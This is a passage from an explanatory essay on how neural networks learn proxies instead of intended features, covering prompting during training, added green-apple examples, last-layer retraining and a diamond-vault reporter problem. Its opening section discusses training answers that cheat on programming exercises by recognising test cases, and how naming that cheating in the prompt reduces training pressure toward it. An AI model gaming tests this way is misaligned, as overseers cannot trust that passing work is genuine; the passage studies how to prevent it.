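Asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt uses gradient starvation to the designer's advantage. Suppose some of the training answers to programming exercises cheat by recognising the test cases. The model gives such an answer a probability p of 0.1 under an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt asks for cheating. The gradient with respect to the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nine times smaller with the second prompt. Because the instruction already makes cheating likely, training pushes the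 model less towards cheating in general. The model can still learn other things from the answers.

The designer need not mark which answers contain the unwanted behaviour, but has to name it in the prompt, so a proxy that nobody has noticed will be left out. An instruction that does not make the behaviour more likely before training does not change the gradient. An instruction that is too broad, such as "write code that passes these tests", may make good answers more likely as well as cheating ones, so the network learns less of what the designer wanted to teach.

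### What ten green apples can do

All of these remedies depend on something that separates the intended feature from the proxy on at least some inputs, such as a group label, a mistake that happens to fall on the right examples, a set of validation images, or a person's description of what to avoid. Even the altered losses need training examples that are exceptions to the proxy, because a colour rule that is always right can give every photograph the same margin.

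Suppose the original source had no green apples, and the designer adds ten correctly labelled ones to its 5,000 red apples and 5,000 limes. This would probably achieve little, because the colour rule would need only about 104 extra bits in total to encode the labels. If an object-type rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, as in the earlier illustration, the description-length theory predicts that the network will keep using colour until there are about 385 green apples.

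The ten photographs are more useful for retraining the last layer of a pretrained network, but they are too few to determine its weights. With ten green apples, ten limes and 512 internal values per photograph, some weighted sum of those values will almost certainly fit any labelling of the 20 photographs, even a random one. The result depends on how prominent object type is among the values and on what else the fitting procedure favours. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero.

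Ten labelled photographs of green apples help most when the designer already has one predictor that uses colour and another that uses object type. One photograph is then enough to choose between them, and using ten makes a lucky result unlikely, because a predictor that guessed at random would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. If neither predictor has learned object type, the designer can't make a good choice between them, however many labels are available.

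The photographs also test a predictor only on the differences they contain. If all ten apples are the same variety and carry the same sticker, a predictor that looks for the sticker will pass. The designer can reduce this risk by photographing several varieties with and without stickers, but must first realize that a predictor could rely on stickers.

Labelling a green apple is easy because people recognise fruit better than the colour rule does. The vault with the diamond is harder to label because the cases that matter are those in which people watching the video are wrong. Designers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. A reporter trained on those labels might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or to predict what the people who staged the theft know.
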